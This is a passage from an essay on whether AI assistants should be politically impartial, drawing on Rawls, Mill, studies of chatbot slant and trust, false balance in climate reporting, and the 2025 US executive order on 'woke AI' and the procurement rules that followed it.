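OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy" and forbids them from steering users through selective emphasis or omission. Anthropic similarly writes that models which unfairly advantage certain views "fail to respect the user's independence".

Respecting people's autonomy seems to require an assistant to be honest about any political slant, rather than to have none. A friend who argues openly for a candidate doesn't violate anyone's autonomy, since giving people reasons is one way of respecting them as thinkers. Anthropic's constitution treats influence as probably manipulative if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing it, or if the person would be upset to learn of it. An assistant that said "I favour lower immigration, and here is why" would pass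 that test.

The best reply is that disclosure may not work. Users who see a label learn that something may be missing, but not what, and in the experiment on obscure political topics and city budgets, recognising a chatbot's slant did not detectably reduce its effect. The objection still partly succeeds, because the autonomy argument is strong against hidden slant and answers secretly matched to the user, but much weaker against an assistant someone has chosen for its declared politics.

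Respecting autonomy can also be a reason to avoid too much balance, since a voter who asks which candidate fits her priorities is already using her own judgement. But someone who lets an assistant do all the weighing hasn't reasoned much, even if the assistant is impartial. Anthropic lists complacency and dependence on AI as dangers in their own right.

### Reasonable disagreement

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked why informed and sincere people still disagree about politics. He answered with a list of ordinary difficulties that he called the "burdens of judgment". Most of them are easy to find in the immigration debate:

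- The evidence is complex and conflicting, as with the effect on rents.
- People who accept the same evidence can weigh it differently, for instance by caring more about tenants or more about would-be immigrants.
- Concepts such as a "fair share" of refugees are vague.
- A refugee and a builder whose wages have fallen bring different experience to the question.
- Every policy sacrifices something of real value.

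None of this requires stupidity or bad faith. The argument continues:

1. On many political questions, people disagree because of these burdens, not because one side is ignorant or dishonest.
2. The people on each side deserve equal respect.
3. An assistant that serves all of them but treats one side's view as correct does not show equal respect.
4. On these questions it should therefore take no side.

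*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) adds that uncertainty about values is the rational response to such disagreement, which gives developers another reason not to choose the values themselves.

Rawls's argument is hard to apply to AI because he was writing about political power. As *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains, he thought citizens had a "duty of civility" to justify their political positions by a shared conception of justice rather than by their own religious or moral doctrines, because political decisions are backed by force. A chatbot cannot tax or arrest anyone, and Rawls did not apply these limits to the media or to private associations. Fisher and colleagues think that principles of neutrality written for the state also apply to AI developers, but they say little about why.

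The argument from the assistant's role is more convincing. Someone who offers to inform everybody has a duty to be fair to them that a columnist does not have. This duty is weaker than the one Rawls described, because a company could avoid it by openly serving only one side.

Rawls is perhaps more useful for deciding which questions call for impartiality. His burdens of judgment explain why people disagree about how many immigrants to admit, but not why some believe that vaccines cause autism. Large studies have contradicted that belief, so an assistant can reject it without disrespecting anyone.

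### Fallibility

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong. The silenced opinion may be true, or partly true. Even if it is false, arguing against it reminds people why they believe the truth. Applied to assistants, the argument runs:

1. Developers hold some mistaken political beliefs, and do not know which ones.
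2. People often discover such mistakes because somebody disagrees with them.
3. A slant shared by most assistants would make disagreement rarer.
4. Developers should therefore not build their own views into assistants, however confident they are.

An assistant built in 1965 might have told millions of people that homosexuality was a mental disorder, as the American psychiatric manual then classified it. It might also have told them that the Soviet economy could overtake the American one by the end of the century, as Paul Samuelson's best-selling economics textbook suggested. Both claims had respectable support, and correcting them required dissent.

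Having several AI companies may not protect against this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from different organisations make similar errors when they forecast events, so a group of them lacks the diversity of a group of people. If the errors of *n* forecasters are equally large on average and each pair has correlation *ρ*, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

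*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between assistants' errors, *ρ*, is set at 0.5 for illustration, five assistants are worth about 1.7 independent forecasters, and adding more assistants can never make the group worth more than two. Most models also share a left lean on questions about American politics, though political slant isn't the same as forecasting error.

However, impartial assistants could also expose everyone to the same narrow range of views. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) warns that convergence may look attractive in a polarised world but can stifle dissent and suppress minority perspectives. If every assistant gave the same two arguments for and against cutting immigration, few users would hear of a third option, such as letting each city set its own quota of work visas. Mill also wanted people to hear arguments from those who believe them, not from a teacher who summarises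 the other side.

Defenders of impartiality can reply that a balanced answer at least includes the opposing case and can link to its best advocates. That is true, but the fallibility argument is mainly a reason to avoid a *shared* slant. By itself, it supports having many openly opinionated assistants about as well as it supports having impartial ones.

### Trust

1. An assistant can inform only people who use it and believe it.
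2. People are less willing to believe an assistant that they think sides with their opponents.
3. An assistant meant to inform everyone should therefore avoid taking sides.

In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, a partisan reputation made ChatGPT 28% less effective at correcting mistaken beliefs. OpenAI itself argues in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that people use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas, and that this "only works if they trust ChatGPT to be objective."

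Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested how much approval an assistant gains or loses by being balanced. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts on 20 contested issues. Participants did not know which model had written an answer or what instructions it had received. The table shows average approval of GPT-5.4's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column averages the two sides with equal weight.

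| Type of answer | People on the conservative side of the issue | People on the liberal side of the issue | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Default, with minimal instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Balanced, with a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Balanced answers scored only 0.06 points lower than answers on the reader's own side, while answers on the opposing side scored 0.27 points lower. Balance was much less welcome on some issues, with approval falling by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

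*Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* notes that readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study liked neutral answers best. This may be because they mostly saw ordinary answers with a slight slant, whereas Stray and colleagues had a model argue openly for the reader's side. Both studies suggest that most people will accept balanced answers.

But people can trust an assistant for bad reasons. Hall told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant, and that people might see even a "just the facts" tone as biased. A company that cared only about approval could leave out any fact that annoyed a large group. It would keep its audience but stop informing them, which would defeat the purpose of earning their trust. Stray and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing questions about values. On questions of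 fact, an assistant should answer accurately even if some people trust it less as a result.

In the trust argument, too, impartiality is only a means to trust. If people trusted an openly partisan assistant, the argument would be no objection to it. Stray and colleagues note that mediators with close ties to a conflict are sometimes effective.

### Which arguments depend on bubbles

The arguments from influence, autonomy and reasonable disagreement do not depend on information bubbles. Suppose a hidden slant shifted everyone to the right and made them agree with each other more. The slant would still give a company too much power, interfere with users' reasoning and treat the left unfairly.

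The argument from fallibility depends on people being in something like Nguyen's epistemic bubble. The danger is smaller if they still hear dissent from newspapers and friends. The argument from trust requires only partisan distrust, which is easier to demonstrate than a bubble.

Bubbles matter most when the alternative to an impartial assistant is one that agrees with the user.

### What developers say and what they gain

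OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says that AI should help people "make up their own minds". The *Model Spec* describes the assistant's goal as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention political objectivity.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) warns that if the company trained models to obey instructions only when they fitted its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The remark is about instructions in general, but it reflects the same concern about the company's power as the argument from concentrated influence.

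Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) aims for people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair and trustworthy. It compares Claude with professionals who serve the public and generally don't volunteer their political opinions. Anthropic also worries that an assistant that promotes its own views could make people's opinions more alike.

The companies also benefit from impartiality, and they say so fairly openly. OpenAI's stated goals include protecting its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. Anthropic tells Claude to weigh reputational, political and financial harm to the company. The approval scores from Stray and colleagues show that a company selling to both sides does best commercially with balanced answers, whereas one selling only to conservatives does best with conservative answers.

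Governments also press AI companies to make their models neutral. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic highlighted its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". The administration had moved to limit federal purchases to models with "ideological neutrality". According to Brookings, the administration's order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological bias, so a company could satisfy the government without being impartial.

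The companies' self-interest doesn't make their reasons false, but it suggests where their commitment to impartiality might weaken. A company has little commercial reason to be fair to a small political minority, or to the opposition in a country where it has few customers. It also has a reason to make exceptions for businesses that pay to build products on its models.

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow businesses some exceptions to impartiality. In one example in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this. Anthropic lets businesses turn off balanced perspectives, for example for debate practice, and does not require companies that use its models through its API to follow its standard of even-handedness. OpenAI is stricter about its own product, ChatGPT, where it promises never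 to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity.

A debating app that gives one-sided answers is harmless because its users know the answers are one-sided. A news app that secretly slanted its answers would violate its users' autonomy just as much as ChatGPT would by doing so. The companies' own reasons for impartiality therefore seem to imply that businesses should at least disclose a political slant.

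### Judges, civil servants, broadcasters and universities

Many institutions already have a duty to be impartial, and Fisher and colleagues cite the media, universities and government as precedents. Each comparison is helpful but limited.

A judge must be impartial between the parties but still rules for one of them. Impartiality depends on how the judge reaches the decision, so an assistant isn't necessarily biased because its answer disappoints one side. But judges owe this duty largely because they have power over people who cannot choose another judge, whereas users can leave an assistant at any time. Judges also publish reasons, and a higher court can overturn them, while users have nowhere to appeal an assistant's answer.

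Britain's civil servants must serve a government of any party equally well. A good AI assistant would be similarly even-handed, writing an equally strong speech for either side. Unlike civil servants, who answer to elected ministers, an assistant answers to a company. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor Yuval Shany criticises Anthropic for addressing its constitution mainly to Claude and underplaying the effects on people.

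The BBC has a duty of impartiality partly because British households that watch live television must help fund it, whatever their politics, but nobody has to pay for ChatGPT. A regulator can also review the same broadcast that viewers saw, whereas generative AI has "no editorial gate to regulate" (*Epistemic Subordination*, 2026), so an overseer would have to test samples of answers.

Until 1987, the US government's "fairness doctrine" required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. The Supreme Court had accepted the rule because broadcast frequencies were scarce. Chatbots face no such physical limit, but the cost of training a leading model keeps the number of serious competitors low.

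The University of Chicago's Kalven Report of 1967 recommended that the university take no collective position on political issues unless they threatened its mission or free inquiry. Its members could then argue freely without opposing an official view. This is a good model for an AI company, which could stay out of disputes that don't concern its work. It fits an assistant less well, because an assistant has no professors to speak when it stays silent. The closest equivalent to a university whose professors argue freely is an assistant that will argue for any side on request.

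A private chatbot lacks the features that most clearly justify these duties, such as power over people's liberty, compulsory funding or a community of scholars. The comparisons are much stronger when a public body adopts an assistant. If a government office uses one to answer citizens' questions, or a state school requires every pupil to use one, people can no longer simply choose another.

### Openly partisan assistants

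The main alternative to impartiality is a market of assistants with declared political views. Its defenders argue that every assistant has a political slant, so the honest course is to label it and let people choose, as they do with newspapers. At a Hoover Institution event, several participants expected such a market to emerge, with measurements of slant showing users how the assistants differ.

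This proposal has advantages. No company or official would have to define the political centre, and no single developer's mistakes would reach everyone. Users who want a conservative or socialist adviser could have one. It would also be easier to meet Mill's demand for advocates who believe what they argue, though it is unclear whether a model can believe anything.

Fisher and colleagues include a version of this idea, "neutrality through diversity", among their ways of approximating neutrality. If *M*ᵢ(*x*) is the answer of assistant *i* to question *x*, the condition for *n* assistants is:

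Var({*M*ᵢ(*x*)}) > *k*, for *i* = 1 to *n*

The answers must vary by more than some threshold *k*. This isn't enough for balance. Four assistants scoring 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right) vary considerably, but they all lean left.

Variety in the market doesn't guarantee variety for any one person. If everyone picks the assistant that shares their views, the result is what Fisher and colleagues call "reflective neutrality", which they rate poorly for safety and fairness. City Journal, a conservative magazine, warns that a uniform slant in mainstream AI could narrow public debate, but also that rival partisan models could entrench echo chambers. Brookings opposes building conservative alternatives. The fear of echo chambers is reasonable, but the effect is not yet established. In the experiment by He and colleagues, more than a third of conservatives chose the chatbot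 with left-leaning sources.

A deeper problem is that the makers of partisan assistants would compete for customers but seldom answer each other's arguments. Conversations with assistants are private, so the makers of a conservative assistant usually cannot respond to what a progressive one told its users. Users could fix this by consulting both, though those who most need to are probably the least likely to do so.

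So far, the market has also offered less choice than the products' labels suggest. When Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025, Gab's Arya was the most conservative, but it answered 42.5% of the questions inconsistently. Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's network Truth Social, runs on Perplexity. It cited a handful of conservative outlets but still scored left of centre. Later products may offer more choice, but rebranding another company's model adds little diversity.

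The market's defenders also appeal to companies' right to speak. In the United States, that right is a serious obstacle to laws that would require neutrality. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a state may not force social media platforms to change the mix of speech they carry just to improve its ideological balance. It is less clear when a chatbot's answer counts as its developer's speech.

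However, although the right to speak limits what governments can demand of developers, it doesn't give developers a reason to build AI that takes sides. A newspaper may legally print letters from only one party, for example, and its readers may still think it should print letters from both.

Partisan and impartial assistants can also coexist. Stray and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to build AI for advocacy, but consider it "an essential public good" to have several widely used assistants that people on all sides trust. A labelled partisan assistant does little harm when its users can easily check its claims with one of these trusted assistants. If everyone used only partisan assistants, people who disagreed about what a bill contained would have no source that both sides accepted.

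## Objections: no neutral point, false balance and who decides

The case for impartial assistants depends on impartial answers being possible, and some critics think they aren't. Others expect impartiality to do harm, because an assistant that won't take sides may protect whoever is already winning or treat a falsehood as one more opinion. Others like the idea of impartial assistants but don't trust anyone to define "impartial".

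### The centre is also a position

Suppose one party wants to admit 300,000 immigrants a year and another wants 100,000. An assistant that recommends 200,000 is still taking a side, that of the voters who want 200,000. Fisher and colleagues argue along these lines that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since the moderate views between left and right are a political position too.

The centre also differs between countries, as the Swedish and American tests showed, and it moves over time. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and about 70% in the early 2020s. A company that sells one assistant worldwide has to choose among these centres, and using the centre of each user's country is a poor solution. An assistant that followed Russian public opinion would treat the invasion of Ukraine as broadly justified, partly because the Russian government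 punishes people who say otherwise.

This is a good objection to an assistant that recommends the midpoint. It is weaker against one that explains what each party wants and why, without recommending 200,000 or any other position. That assistant must still decide which parties to include and how much to say about each.

Fisher and colleagues also find neutrality paradoxical because it rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Someone who rejects tolerance will correctly see a tolerant assistant as an opponent. But an assistant can be impartial between the parties to a dispute without being neutral about whether impartiality is good, just as a football referee can be fair to both teams while believing that football should have rules.

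They base their technical argument on biased training text, biased raters and the chance involved in every answer. These problems are real, but they show only that assistants will make mistakes.

### Neutral aims and neutral effects

Rawls distinguished different meanings of state neutrality. Under neutrality of aim, the state must do nothing "intended to favor or promote" one view of life over another. Under neutrality of effect, its actions must also not make any such view more likely to spread.

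Rawls thought a just state could be neutral in its aims but not in its effects. For example, a state that teaches all children their constitutional rights will teach them that leaving their religion is not a crime. Some strict religious communities will probably lose members as a result, even if nobody intended it. Dai and Xiao (2025) write in *Embracing Contradiction* that Rawls considered it futile to try to counteract such effects, and that the philosopher Joseph Raz reached a similar conclusion about "comprehensive neutrality", which would cover even the ideals that people will adopt in the future.

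AI assistants can't be neutral in their effects either. When people asked a neutral chatbot about the Lacey Act and other obscure liberal causes, support for those causes rose in both parties. An accurate description of a ballot measure will usually help one side, because the measure will sound better or worse once people understand it.

A rule applied equally to everyone can still affect one political group more than another. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2024) found that after the 2020 American election, users who had shared pro-Trump hashtags were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended from Twitter as users who had shared pro-Biden ones. The pro-Trump group had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. A rule against such links would therefore have affected Trump supporters more, even if Twitter had enforced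 it identically for everyone.

Neutrality of aim is a more realistic standard, but it has two weaknesses. Fisher and colleagues point out that outsiders can't reliably tell what a decision-maker truly intends. A developer can also produce a slanted assistant without meaning to, and much of the left lean researchers have measured on American questions may have arisen this way.

For AI assistants, judging the answer itself makes more sense. Readers can check whether an answer describes each side in terms that side would accept and holds both to the same standard of evidence, without knowing what the developer intended or who will gain votes.

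### Degrees of neutrality

Perfect neutrality may be impossible, but some answers can still be more neutral than others. Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", though he thought governments should promote good ways of life rather than stay neutral between them. Fisher and colleagues base their case for approximating neutrality on his point and propose eight techniques for doing so.

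This reply has a problem. We can tell which of two kitchens is cleaner because we know what a kitchen with no dirt would look like. But if the political spectrum has no neutral point, it isn't obvious what "closer to neutral" means.

People can sometimes agree on which answer is closer without agreeing on the point itself. Place two answers on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), with *y* to the right of *x*. Answer *y* is closer than *x* to a neutral point *n* whenever *n* is greater than (*x* + *y*)/2, the point halfway between them. If everyone places *n* somewhere between *a* and *b*, they will all consider *y* more neutral as long as:

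*a* > (*x* + *y*)/2

Suppose some people put the neutral point at 40 and others at 60. If a developer moves an answer from 10 to 30, it gets closer to both points, so everyone should agree that it has become more neutral. If the developer moves it from 35 to 55, it gets farther from 40 but closer to 60, so the first group will think the answer got worse and the second will think it improved.

People can see that GPT-5.5's score of 24 to 1 in The Washington Post's test was lopsided without locating the exact centre. But when two assistants are only mildly slanted, the question of which is closer to neutral may have no answer.

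Dai and Xiao draw a helpful comparison with research on fairness in algorithms. Mathematicians have proved that a program that predicts, say, who will repay a loan cannot satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once unless its predictions are perfect or the groups it compares repay at the same rate. However, Bell and colleagues studied 18 real datasets and found plenty of models that roughly satisfied all the definitions they tested when they allowed small gaps between groups. Dai and Xiao conclude that developers should keep several conflicting measures of a concept such as neutrality rather than pick one. This seems sensible, though nobody has shown that the conflicts between measures of political neutrality are as mild in practice.

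### Does refusing to take sides help the stronger side?

The philosopher Alan Montefiore imagined two children who ask their father to settle a quarrel. If he refuses to intervene, the older and stronger child will win. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position in politics also implicitly favours the stronger side. Critics have used this reasoning to argue that inaction worsens racism in the United States and that neutral countries often help the stronger side in a war.

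The lack of a neutral point is a strong objection to assistants that refuse to discuss politics. Suppose a well-funded campaign for a ballot measure reaches 80% of voters with its advertisements, while its opponents reach 20%. If assistants won't discuss the measure, the advertisements are more likely to decide the vote. Fisher and colleagues add that refusals could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Even stating a bare fact can seem partisan. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the assistant replies only that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as an endorsement of 30%.

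Most voters in the example have already heard the case for the measure, so they mainly learn the case against it from an answer that presents both sides. That helps the weaker campaign, whereas silence helps the stronger one, so neither is neutral in effect. But a balanced answer at least leaves people better informed.

Balance may still favour the status quo. Someone who reads two good arguments may end up undecided, and a voter who is unsure about a ballot measure may vote no to be safe. This works against anyone who wants large changes, on the left or the right. It doesn't consistently help one party, because the status quo includes both low taxes that conservatives want to keep and welfare programmes that progressives want to protect.

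An assistant could compensate by giving the weaker side extra help, but it would first have to work out which side that is. Opponents of abortion are powerful in Texas and weak in California. Republicans may see themselves as the weaker side because of universities and newsrooms, while Democrats may point to the Supreme Court. Being weaker also doesn't make a side right, since people who believe the Earth is flat have little power. The developer would be choosing which movements deserve extra help, and the argument from concentrated influence is a good reason not to give companies that choice.

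### False balance in climate reporting

False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. The best-known case is newspaper coverage of climate change. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied articles in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes could explain it. Another 35% covered both but emphasised the human contribution.

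In 1988 some of this balance was defensible, because the evidence was much thinner than it was by 2002. Newspaper coverage later became more accurate. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined newspapers in five countries from 2005 to 2019 and found that about 90% of articles represented the science accurately. In 2018 the BBC, despite its duty of impartiality, told its staff that they did not need a "denier" to balance climate change discussions.

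The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) showed that false balance can mislead people even when they know how many experts are on each side. He gave participants the exact counts for various questions, and some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments saw less difference between questions on which experts largely agreed and questions on which they were divided.

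False balance is a danger for AI assistants because a developer could easily train one to write a paragraph for each side of every question. Fisher and colleagues list this "both-sidesism" among the drawbacks of presenting every reasonable view. The remedy is to decide what kind of question the user is asking, which is easier for some than for others.

### Three kinds of question

**Are humans warming the climate?** The evidence is conclusive. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. An assistant should say yes and explain how scientists know. It can describe some people's doubts, but it shouldn't present them as equally well supported.

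That answer doesn't settle what to do about warming. How fast a country should cut its emissions depends partly on how people weigh today's energy bills against harm to later generations. An assistant that treated the case for a carbon tax as scientifically proven would make the opposite mistake to false balance.

Whether a government should care as much about would-be immigrants as about its own citizens is a question of values that no study could answer. An assistant that sets out the main positions doesn't create false balance, because the evidence doesn't favor any of them. It would mislead people if it implied that experts had found the answer.

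**Do voter-identification laws reduce turnout?** Many American states require voters to show identification. Democrats often argue that these laws keep eligible people from voting, and Republicans that they prevent fraud. The question is factual, but the evidence is mixed:

- The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2014 that new requirements had cut turnout by about two to three percentage points in Kansas and Tennessee.
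- Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons (2021) used nationwide records from 2008 to 2018 and found no significant negative effect of strict laws on turnout, either overall or among any racial group. They also found no effect on fraud.
- Justin Grimmer and Jesse Yoder (2022) found that North Carolina's law did deter people without identification, some of whom stayed away even after a court had suspended it.

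These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 4% of registered voters lack the right identification and the law stops one in ten of them from voting. Turnout falls by 0.4 percentage points, which a national study could easily miss, but in a state with a million registered voters that is 4,000 people who didn't vote because of the law.

A good answer would explain that most large studies find voter ID laws have little effect on overall turnout, that the laws still stop some eligible people from voting, and that there is little sign that they reduce fraud. Each party would find something to dislike in that answer. An assistant could also slant it without saying anything false, by opening with "no significant effect" for one user and "keeps eligible citizens from voting" for another. Whether the laws are worth having also depends on how people weigh a few thousand lost votes against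 other aims, such as public confidence in elections.

### Where the line is disputed

People disagree about which questions the evidence has settled, and institutions sometimes treat a question as settled too early. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, as the US government investigated whether the virus had come from a laboratory. An assistant that followed Facebook's first policy would have told people that an open question was settled. But if it treated every settled question as open in case the experts were wrong, it would be useless on vaccines and climate change. The best it can do is report how strong the evidence is and change its answer when the evidence changes.

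Accurate answers can also look partisan. Suppose a test has ten factual questions, and the accurate answer pleases the left on seven and the right on three. An assistant that answers every question accurately will seem to lean left by seven to three. To score five to five, it would have to get at least two answers wrong. As with political quizzes, a different choice of questions could make the same assistant seem to lean right.

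Plenty of facts are unwelcome on each side of politics. Many conservatives dislike hearing that humans are warming the climate, or that immigrants in the United States go to prison less often than people born there. Many progressives dislike hearing that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than fossil fuels per unit of electricity, or that rent control tends to reduce the supply of rental homes.

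Fisher and colleagues warn that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who insists on equal representation may have to include misinformation. That is a good reason not to require equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing conclusions on questions of fact. But a developer who believes the facts favor one political side may use this as an excuse to stop looking for errors that favor that side too. It is fairer to test whether the assistant applies the same standard of evidence to a claim regardless of which side welcomes it.

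### Moral questions that may not be open

Some moral questions seem as settled as any scientific one. If a user asks whether slavery was wrong, an assistant makes a mistake by offering arguments for and against. Such an answer insults people whose ancestors were enslaved and makes the defence of slavery look respectable. Critics conclude that an assistant should not treat anyone's basic rights as debatable.

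Defenders of impartiality can accept most of this, because they ask assistants to stay neutral only on questions where people reasonably disagree. But it is hard to decide which moral disagreements are unreasonable, and Fisher and colleagues note that Rawls deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague.

Public opinion alone is a poor guide. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, compared with 94% in 2021. An assistant that followed the consensus of 1958 would have treated the question as settled and given the wrong answer.

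Another possible test is whether a view denies that some people are the equals of others. This rules out defenses of slavery and racial segregation, but it doesn't help much with the disputes that divide people today. Opponents of abortion believe it violates the fetus's right to life, and supporters of abortion rights believe a ban violates the woman's right to control her own body. If an assistant refused to debate basic rights, each side would demand that it treat the question as settled in their favor. Similarly, some people see a debate about transgender women in women's sport as an attack on the equality of transgender people, while others see it as a question of fairness to other women.

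A cautious developer could require both conditions, treating a moral question as settled only when the rejected view denies people's equality and nearly everyone across the political spectrum rejects it. In 1958 this rule would have left interracial marriage an open question, which looks inadequate today but is much better than the answer most Americans would have given then. The drawback is that an assistant will sometimes politely describe a view that later generations find appalling.

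An assistant can also discuss a question it treats as closed. A history student who asks how slaveholders defended slavery needs an accurate account of their arguments, and an assistant can give one without suggesting that they might have been right.

### The arbiter's interests

Someone has to decide where to draw these lines, and everyone who could has an interest in the result. Developers want customers and government contracts. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, reported that Anthropic's model scored 94% on the company's own test of political bias, above OpenAI's at 89% but slightly below Google's and xAI's. A company has little reason to publish a test that its own product fails, though this test may still be good.

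Governments also have a stake, because they want favourable answers about their own policies. Among governments, the United States has made the most developed attempt to define neutrality for AI.

### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy language models only if they follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's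 answers, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

In the order's opening section, the administration objects to models that suppress facts about race or sex, and to the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". The section names no right-wing doctrine. Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures.

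The neutrality rule prohibits only judgments that developers encode intentionally, so a model that leaned left because of its training text could comply. An openly partisan model could also comply in principle, because the order lets vendors meet the rule by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents.

The order's list can also conflict with its demand for truth. Whether unconscious bias affects how employers treat applicants is partly a factual question, and researchers disagree about how well the usual tests for it predict behaviour. A truthful assistant would explain that evidence, but a cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the subject.

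### From the order to the contracts

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, its guidance to agencies on how to apply the order. The guidance repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

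At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. None of these has to include a test of political slant. Agencies may also ask for more, such as results from tests that use paired prompts on political topics.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the aim of unbiased AI but thinks this approach is too weak. Vendors can assess themselves, complaints often go only to the vendor, and agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organisation had joined others in warning the budget office that Grok broke the government's rules, citing its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and statements that appeared to question the Holocaust's death toll. The government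 kept expanding its use of Grok. If that account is right, officials have been less strict with a product whose failures don't resemble those described in the order.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, went further in a draft contract clause early in 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause again named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma, and it banned intentional partisan judgments without the exception for those that users can see. It would also have let the government test models with its own benchmarks without having to disclose them. Outsiders can't check a secret test for slant, so they would have had to trust the administration's idea of neutrality.

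Companies objected to a revised version that summer. An industry coalition quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) argued that contractors who only operate or resell someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Others complained that the term "unbiased AI principles" was vague.

The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, with formal rulemaking still to follow. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the ban on partisan judgments had mostly disappeared. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual and objective. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and it can suspend a model at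 any time.

By contrast, a Pentagon memo of October 20 states that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory and supplies standard contract language, which Pentagon buyers can adapt to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Whether a model counted as neutral in late 2026 could therefore depend on which agency was buying it.

### For and against the order

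Supporters can argue that a government serving citizens of every party should not buy tools that lecture them, especially when those citizens can't go elsewhere. The pictures of the Founding Fathers were also a failure, and showed that a developer's attempt to correct one bias can create another.

*Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a law professor's analysis, defends the order's principles but mocks the rhetoric around them. Rozenshtein calls thoroughgoing neutrality a fantasy but distinguishes it from "weak" neutrality, under which an assistant shouldn't take firm, unsolicited stances on contested issues, or should at least make clear when it does. Most people can tell an open-minded conversation partner from a dogmatic activist, and it is reasonable for a government to prefer the first. The disclosure rule might also push more companies to publish their system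 prompts.

Critics reply that the order itself takes a side. In an article carried by Jewish World Review, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said the order rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. Trump's remarks support this reading. On the day of the signing, he said Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

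Brookings contrasts the order with President Biden's, which treated discrimination by AI as the bias to prevent, whereas Trump considers much of that effort biased. Each administration looked mainly for the kind of bias it feared, which is what we would expect if the objection about interested arbiters is right.

The order's text is better than its critics allow, because the words "partisan or ideological judgments" would cover a right-wing slant as well as a left-wing one. Its list of doctrines, however, is a more serious flaw than its supporters admit. Whether the order is applied to both kinds of slant depends on how officials enforce it, and the continued use of Grok is not encouraging.

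### The First Amendment

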